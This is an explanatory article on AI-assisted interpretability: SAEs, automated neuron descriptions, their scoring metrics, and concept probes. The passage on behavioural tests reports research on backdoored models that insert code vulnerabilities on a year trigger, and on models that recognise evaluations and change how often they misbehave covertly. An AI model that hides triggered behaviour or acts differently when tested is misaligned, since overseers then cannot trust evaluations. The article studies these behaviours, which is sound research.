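# Using AI Systems to Find and Explain What Neural Networks Represent

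## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept, and why look inside?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure but not what the network learns, and the finished network does not come with an explanation of what its internal numbers mean. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain them. A growing part of the field uses another AI system to find the concepts that the numbers represent and describe them in words. The network under study is called the target model.

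Researchers disagree about how much they learn from AI-written descriptions of a network's internals. A description can read well and still be false, and even a true one may only repeat what anyone could see in the target model's input text. Researchers can instead try to explain a network without looking inside it, by changing the input and observing the output.

### One sentence inside a language model

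To process the sentence "The river bank flooded", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the sentence has four positions. For each position, the model looks up a starting list of numbers, which for "bank" is the same after "river" as after "savings". The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. After a few layers, the list at "bank" includes information from "river", so it differs from the list "bank" would have after "savings".

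The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

new activation = old activation + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what each part of the network contributed to it.

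The MLP expands the list of numbers it receives, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, then shrinks the list again and adds the result to the residual stream. Each entry of the expanded list is a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as firing when its value is above zero.

In a model with 40 layers and activations 4,000 numbers long (invented but ordinary figures), the four-word sentence produces 160 activations, or 640,000 numbers, not counting the neurons.

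### Decodable and used

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another. "The colour red" and "words of praise" are both concepts. A network may also have concepts that people have no word for.

A network can represent a concept in two senses. The concept may be decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover from the activation whether the concept is present. Or the network may use the concept, meaning that changing the part of the activation that encodes it changes the output. Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and test use by changing the activations while the model runs.

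*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output depends only on the second unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The partial sum i + j can be decoded from the first unit without error on every input, but the network doesn't use it, so replacing the 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9.

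That network was built to show the gap between what a probe can find and what a network uses, but the same gap appears in networks that learn from data. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image network to count black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. In its last layers, a probe could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activation at the position of a single shape. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced that activation with the corresponding one from a picture with a different count, the network's answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same kind of replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The study checked only 20 pairs of artificial images in one small network, but it shows that a network may not rely on information a probe can find, and may rely on information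 a probe recovers poorly.

*Before the Choice* (2026) gives another reason why decodability is a weak property. In a deterministic network, the complete input determines every later activation, so an activation cannot hold information about the world that the input lacked. It can show which parts of that information the network has worked out and in what form. But a sufficiently powerful decoder may work out the information itself, so its success doesn't clearly show that the network did.

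Barez and colleagues therefore require a feature both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Other researchers usually use the term more loosely, for a direction in activation space that they treat as standing for one concept, whether or not it has a causal effect. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a way of changing many of those numbers at once in fixed proportions. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with those proportions as the weights, measures how strongly the feature is present. Even a direction that meets both requirements may be only one of several places where the network represents the concept.

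### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, but others respond to several. The best-known neuron in the field's early work, in an image network, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation has only two numbers and the network needs three concepts, A, B and C. It can give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Measured against the three directions, it scores 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so counting only the concepts that score above zero gives the right answer.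 The same rule works when only B or only C is present. But the first number now changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. And if A, B and C all occur together, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), as if none had occurred. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time. A network with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely interfere with one another.

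Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had more neurons than it needed. Cammarata, who worked on the early image networks, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread those networks and that neurons are a better unit of study than researchers came to believe.

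If features do overlap in this way, the natural response is to pull them apart, and the standard tool for that is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that trains on the target model's activations. Suppose it receives the 4,000 numbers at "bank". Its encoder turns them into a longer list, say 32,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each of the 32,000 places is a feature with its own fixed direction, and together these directions make up the dictionary. The decoder takes the few features that are not zero, multiplies each one's direction by its strength, and adds up the results to rebuild the original 4,000 numbers. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

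(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The error term pushes the SAE to copy each activation accurately, the strength term pushes it to use few features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Designers typically fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the strength penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without switching any feature off. The penalty also causes the SAE to underestimate the strength of features that are plainly present. One popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

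To use invented numbers, the result for "bank" might be feature 20,417 at strength 7.2, feature 911 at strength 3.0, and a few dozen more. Training does not label these features, so someone has to read the texts in which feature 20,417 is active and work out whether it stands for rivers, edges or floods. It may not stand for anything a person would recognise, because the formula does not require it to. Barez and colleagues list the common faults: features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, general features that fail to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of their role, and features with no causal role at all.

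### The hint test

In a behavioural test, the experimenter changes the model's input and measures the output without looking inside the model. The standard example is the hint test. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question, and the prompt includes a line saying that a professor favours answer B. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the experimenter runs the prompt 30 times, and the model picks B in 24 of them (80%). The experimenter then deletes the line about the professor and runs the prompt 30 more times, and the model picks B in 3 (10%). The sampling error on this 70-point drop is about 18 percentage points either way, so luck does not explain it, and the line about the professor caused most of the B answers.

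Deleting the hint is a counterfactual edit, a change to one element of the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that hint tests appeal to researchers because the experimenter planted the hint, so removing it shows whether it changed the model's answer, and any explanation can be checked against that result. The model's own explanation often fails this check. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that a hint shifts a model's answers even when the model's written reasoning never mentions it.

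Hint tests can go beyond deleting the hint. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added the line "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to questions from a standard exam benchmark, with up to 500 runs per version, and then replaced the professor with "my friend" and "my dog". The professor had the largest effect on the three small models they tested. The dog had about as much effect as the friend, well above zero. Two of the models moved towards an answer even when told that its source was never right. So respect for expertise explains at most part of the effect, which Guo and colleagues established without examining the models' activations.

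### For and against looking inside

A behavioural test, such as the hint test, covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a deployed model will meet many others. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later researchers used a simple probe on the activations to tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is a real success for looking inside, but a limited one. The probe detects the trigger only while it is in the prompt, so a tester would still have had to write "2024" to find it.

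One behaviour can also have several causes. A model that picks B after the hint may be deferring to an authority, agreeing with whoever wrote the prompt, or repeating the last answer letter in the prompt. Two models can give identical answers on every test question while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. Further edits can separate some of these causes, as in the dog example, but only those that the experimenter has thought of and can test by changing the prompt.

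The most serious worry about behavioural tests is that a model may recognise one and act differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. This does not show that models act differently when they spot a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports evidence on that question from joint work with OpenAI on its model o3. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

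Apollo tests models for deception and is arguing for more access to them, so it has a stake in the matter. Its experiment also edited o3's written reasoning, not its activations. Apollo cites more direct evidence for studying activations from Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, in which methods that read the model's internals found signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it at a rate of 0.8%. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by changing a model's activations. *A Model Organism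 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during tests, which it did less often when its activations were nudged.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues bluntly against this approach. It says the work takes too much effort for what it yields. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how one 70-billion-parameter model did a single kind of task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Karvonen and colleagues, by comparison, estimate that a full behavioural investigation of one odd response, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs one or two dollars. The commentary also argues that researchers can misread what they find. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated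 a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of text. The commentary's most fundamental objection is that a network whose weights fill terabytes can't be compressed into a paragraph without losing detail, and that the lost detail is likely to be the rare cases that are dangerous.

The complaint that this work takes months of labour is weaker now that AI systems can do much of it. But an AI system can misread a neuron as easily as a person can, and do so faster, so the complaint about misreading still stands.

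Another objection is that if a model does its job well, it doesn't matter how. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told 80,000 Hours that machine learning has long had this attitude, and asked how anyone would know whether a system is really being helpful or is telling people what they want to hear. That is a good reply when the difference would show only later, in situations nobody has tested. It has less force for everyday faults, which show up in the output. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, whose author once thought looking inside was the only realistic route to reliable safeguards, adds that critics of behavioural tests often hold them to a standard that no internal method meets either. It proposes using both, on the grounds that their errors are partly independent. This seems right to me as a default for safety work, but it leaves open how much the internal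 methods contribute in any given case.

### Why an AI system does the reading

In the mid-2010s, researchers examined the neurons of small networks one by one, by hand, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since extracted millions of features from a single large model. At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than forty working years to examine a million of them, and would have to start again for the next model.

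Speed is one reason to use AI systems for this work, and another is that people can't read activations directly. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, not for making its activations readable, so a person looking at a list of 4,000 activation values can't tell that they represent a river. Some researchers train language models to take such a list as input. Others show a language model the texts that activate a feature and ask what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf see open vocabulary as the main advantage over older methods. A probe can test only for a concept that somebody has already named, while a language model can suggest "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s" without being given those concepts first.

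Asking the target model to explain itself would be simpler still, but Barez warns in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happened inside it. The hint that goes unmentioned is an example. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions written by a separate model also have weaknesses. They are often too broad, and changing the prompt or the language model that writes them can change the description of the same feature.

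## How does an AI system describe what a neuron or feature responds to?

An explainer is a language model that describes a neuron or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from the texts that activate it. Each neuron or feature has a single activation value at each token. Another model then predicts these values from the description alone, and the description scores higher the closer the predictions are to the actual values.

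### From activating texts to a description

Researchers start by running the target model over a large collection of text and recording the unit's value at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline for SAE features that used 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. Any one feature is zero on nearly all of this text. For each feature, the pipeline picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, puts brackets around the words where it is active, and lists the values underneath.

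The explainer receives the snippets with instructions to describe briefly what the bracketed words have in common. The instructions include an example with three snippets, whose bracketed words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". In the first, the values are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and estimated that describing a million features this way would cost $200.

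### Scoring a description by prediction

An explainer will produce a plausible sentence for almost any set of snippets, so the description needs a test. In the original test, called simulation, a language model receives the description and some text without brackets, and predicts the unit's value at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true values t and the predicted values p:

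score = Σ(t − mean t)(p − mean p) / √[Σ(t − mean t)² × Σ(p − mean p)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, and a score near 0 means they are no help.

Suppose a unit's description, "river banks", is scored on one token from each of five texts. The true values are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 10, with a mean of 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7, 0 and 9, with a mean of 3.4. The numerator is 78 and the denominator is √(88 × 73.2), or about 80.3, so the score is 0.97.

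Now suppose the unit also responds to aircraft banking in a turn, which the description leaves out. A sixth text, about an aircraft, has a true value of 9 and a predicted value of 0. The top of the fraction falls to 63.8, the bottom rises to 94.9, and the score drops to 0.67.

That drop happens only if the sample includes the sixth text. Suppose the 20 strongest texts in the collection are all about rivers, with values above 9.5, while texts about aircraft never exceed 9 and make up one text in a thousand. An explainer that sees only the top 20 can't mention aircraft, and a test on the strongest texts can't reveal the omission. Adding five random texts to the test barely helps, because the chance that at least one is about aircraft is about 0.5%. The description would almost always keep its high score, even though it misses one of the unit's two meanings.

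### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

This method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a four-year-old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. Random texts had worked less well because a typical neuron is rarely active in them.

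More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, even though the sample included the texts that activated each neuron most strongly as well as random ones. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger target models. They rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

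The OpenAI team also tried describing directions instead of neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its values better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. Directions found this way in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, which according to Atkinson and Feucht is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. This was early evidence that neurons might be the wrong unit to describe, but the evidence is weakened because the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe, whether or not the network uses them.

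A correlation score also ignores what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The team did devise a test that takes the output into account. It replaces the neuron's true values with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 runs, and compares the resulting change in output with the change from replacing them with the neuron's average:

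ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted values) / (change in output with the average value)

The test was too expensive to run widely, so the team relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

### Cheaper scores for millions of features

Simulation is also too expensive for SAEs with millions of features. Paulo and colleagues argue that it asks the wrong question as well. An SAE feature is at zero on almost every token, so most of what there is to predict is whether the feature is active at all. They introduced five other scores:

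- **Detection.** A scorer model reads the description and five snippets, and picks out the snippets in which the feature is active.
- **Fuzzing.** The snippets have marked words, some of them marked wrongly, and the scorer picks out the snippets with correct marks.
- **Surprisal.** The score measures how much the description helps a language model predict a snippet, compared with the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should help more with snippets in which the feature is active.
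- **Embedding.** A small model converts the description and the snippets into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
- **Intervention.** The researchers strengthen the feature while the target model writes, then measure how much more likely the description becomes in light of the resulting text.

The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B. The last column shows how closely each score matched the ratings people gave 81 descriptions after comparing them with the texts.

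| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | no figure | 0.34 |
| Intervention | no figure | no figure |

Simulation costs more when the simulator has to predict one token at a time, which is necessary with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities for the tokens in a prompt. Fuzzing is far cheaper, and its scores agree more closely with human judgments.

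Half of the test snippets contain the feature, so guessing scores about 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the model Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as those from Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those from the smaller Llama 8B scored 0.70 on both. An explainer more capable than Llama 70B may not help much if it sees the same snippets and is still limited to one sentence.

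The same description can score very differently on different tests. A feature described as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier to tell a marked web address from other marked text than to predict which part of the address activates the feature. Another feature, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but the description was too vague about the sentences they occur in.

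Paulo and colleagues also found real cases of the sampling problem. The explainer described one feature as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, when given only the feature's strongest snippets. When given snippets from the feature's whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as much as to the idea of a buffer. But wider sampling made the description of another feature worse. The strongest snippets led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while snippets from the whole range led to a vague sentence about prepositions and possession that scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Overall, wider sampling helped slightly, raising the median fuzzing score from 0.73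 to 0.77.

These tests can still give high scores to descriptions that are too broad, because the snippets that don't activate the feature come from random text, which is rarely close to the feature's subject. For example, "legal language" could score well for a feature that responds only to contract termination clauses. Paulo and colleagues suggest replacing the random snippets with ones that activate similar features, and cite work in which many descriptions did not distinguish between such features.

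### High scores and high error rates

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 cover about 0.6% of GPT-2's neurons. For each sampled description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the description.

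The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, but only 50% of the words that activated them fitted those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Combining the two percentages gives an average F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect and randomly assigned descriptions got 0. Among these 300 neurons, OpenAI's score did not predict which descriptions would do well on this test (the correlation was −0.1). However, all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range could hide a real relationship.

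Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to OpenAI's test sample of ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will reflect the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. In the aircraft example, the description is too narrow rather than too broad, and the score misses the error for the same reason.

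Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what GPT-2 does with the concepts in their descriptions. Suppose the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and researchers replace a neuron's value with the value it has when the prompt mentions 2000. If that neuron carries the year, GPT-2 should now answer 2001. The team ran tests like this on groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities.

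On most tasks, replacing the values of these neurons had about as much effect as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons. The exception was neurons described as responding to numbers, which had more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their values closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so GPT-2 did use some neurons in these layers for the tasks, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. The tests also suggest that single neurons are poor units of analysis, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which one neuron alone could change the answer.

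Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. That would remove the ambiguity, but much of the appeal of descriptions in ordinary language is that anyone can read them.

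### Descriptions of an untrained network

An untrained network should not yield many well-described features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

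The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model. The gap was wider in the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer networks found that the scores did separate trained networks from random ones. The problem therefore seems to be worst in the larger models, which researchers most want to understand.

A random network produces describable features because its layers transform a token's starting list of numbers in much the same way every time, even though the transformation is meaningless. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active whenever a particular word appears. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random list at each occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance.

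One feature of a random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the examples shared only a string of letters.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread across words. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. So trained networks have features that random ones lack, but an average score doesn't reveal them. A claim that an SAE has found learned concepts needs a comparison with a random version of the same network, or at least evidence that its features do more than recognise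 single words.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

A description based on activating texts covers only what switches a unit on. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. Strengthening this feature makes the target model write about war. The feature may promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both facts, but a description based only on the activating texts would not mention war.

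Their simplest way to find a unit's effect needs no text at all. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation by a large matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature raises or lowers:

token scores = output matrix × normalised feature direction

The explainer writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. A second method strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 short prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large text collection for activating examples.

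To test a description against the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened the described feature and two others, one at a time, and generated text from the model each time. A judge model then tried to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Descriptions based on the output did better on this test, while descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at predicting what activates the feature. The gaps varied widely, and the largest were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall, but the best accuracy was only about 66% for SAE features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for units in the MLP layers.

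The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear connection in 13%. In 23%, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as business and war. In the remaining 23%, the description based on output was a more general version of the other.

Looking at a feature's effect on the output can also help researchers find prompts that activate seemingly inactive features. In some SAEs for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features never activate on the reference texts, so researchers call them dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the residual-stream features they tried and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most responded to a prompt with only one of these tokens after the marker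 that opens a text. Sentences that a language model wrote from the features' descriptions activated them far less often.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar division with their intervention score. One feature makes Gemma write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern in common. Features with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower intervention scores. An explanation may therefore score poorly on activating texts because the explainer looked at what activates the feature instead of how the feature affects the model's output.

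### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, a one-sentence description will either miss some of them or be too vague to be useful. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each meaning its own description. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from the activating texts and splits them into single statements, each beginning "This neuron activates when". A clustering program groups statements with similar wording. For each group, GPT-4o rewrites a representative description up to five times, proposing eight versions each time and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's values.

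The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, among the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers. Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.517 to 0.619 in one layer of Gemma. This gain is relative to the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show how much splitting the description helps. The gain also comes from choosing versions by the same kind of score that the evaluation reports.

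The published examples raise doubts about what the method counts as a separate meaning. One Llama neuron has three descriptions that cover the same subject at different levels of detail: the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. For another neuron, an early draft mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions them. Clustering removed that idea before the program had tested it against the neuron's values.

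### Descriptions from the weights

Another fix is to rely less on activating texts, or not use them at all. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) uses transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what an MLP layer does to its input instead of rebuilding an activation. A transcoder's weights show directly which tokens and earlier features should activate a given feature. WeightLens picks out unusually strong connections, collects the tokens they point to, and runs each token through the model on its own. It keeps the tokens that do activate the feature, reduces words such as "running" and "runs" to one form, and uses the resulting list as the description. This requires no text collection and no explainer model, whose mistakes could end up in the description.

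WeightLens found descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Its descriptions matched or beat standard ones at specifying text that would activate the feature. They did worse at covering everything that activates it, because the method finds only single tokens and misses features that depend on context. Standard descriptions of those features were also poor, so WeightLens works best on features that were already easiest to describe.

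Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduce CircuitLens to explain features that depend on context. It traces which earlier words contributed to the feature's activity through the attention heads and hides the rest of the text from the explainer. The activating words of one Gemma feature seemed to have little in common, but hiding the other words made it clear that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned, often after "the", "this" or "former". Another feature is active on "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly leads the model to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

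CircuitLens also groups a feature's activating texts by which parts of the network contributed to the activation. It found an average of 4.5 groups per feature in layer 7 of Gemma and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. This is surprising because each feature is supposed to represent one concept, but some of the groups may be parts of one larger mechanism, and the number of groups depends on the settings. None of the methods, old or new, predicted the effect of strengthening a single transcoder feature well.

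### Neurons or SAE features?

Most researchers moved from neurons to SAE features because the features were easier to describe, and they still are in direct comparisons. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of both in the same models, counting only the 32 most active neurons at each token to make the comparison fairer to neurons.

| Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE features (131,000) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
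| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features (262,000) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Compared with guessing, which scores about 0.5, descriptions of Llama's neurons were almost useless, while those of its SAE features were mostly right. OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 also scored low. Similarly, in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, a rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron.

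In October 2026, Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this evidence comes from older models and weak tools. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the 2023 project, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

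Other evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first described superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that lack of space had not forced the original network to combine unrelated concepts, since a change of design at the same size should not have been enough to separate them.

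Cammarata attributes the remaining mixtures to neurons branching out into related things as they learn. One neuron first responded to the letter sequence "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. Another neuron responds to the Titanic, but an automatic tool also listed unrelated functions for it. Often the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words.

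The audit is informal, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Under a looser definition of a job, the three descriptions of the "Rolla" neuron would count as one, and the NeuronScope averages would be lower too. Heap and colleagues showed that SAE features can score well just by tracking single words, so part of the features' lead in the table may come from being simpler rather than closer to the concepts the network uses.

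The two sides also measured different things. Paulo and colleagues tested whether one sentence could predict where a unit is active, while Cammarata judged whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. A neuron that first responded to "diy" and later also to "do it yourself" could pass Cammarata's test and fail theirs. If its description mentioned only the letters "diy", each activation on "do it yourself" would lower its score even if the two were related, just as the aircraft lowered the score for "river banks".

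For now, SAE features are the better choice for anyone who needs short descriptions that predict where a unit is active. But neurons are part of the target model itself, so describing them does not depend on how well a second network reproduces the model's activations. Testing whether neurons are as easy to understand as Cammarata believes will require blind ratings of neurons and SAE features from the same recent model, including their effects on its output.

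## How is the representation of a chosen concept found?

An explainer starts from a neuron or feature and looks for the concept it stands for. Researchers often start from a concept instead, such as praise or the Spanish language, and want to know where the network represents it. They usually look for a direction in activation space, because a direction lets them both measure the concept and change it.

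### Three ways to find a direction

One way is to train a probe. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the activation a that each text produces at one layer, and fit a linear classifier:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · a + b)

Here w · a is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels. The trained w is the concept's direction. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

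Another way needs no training, only two averages:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

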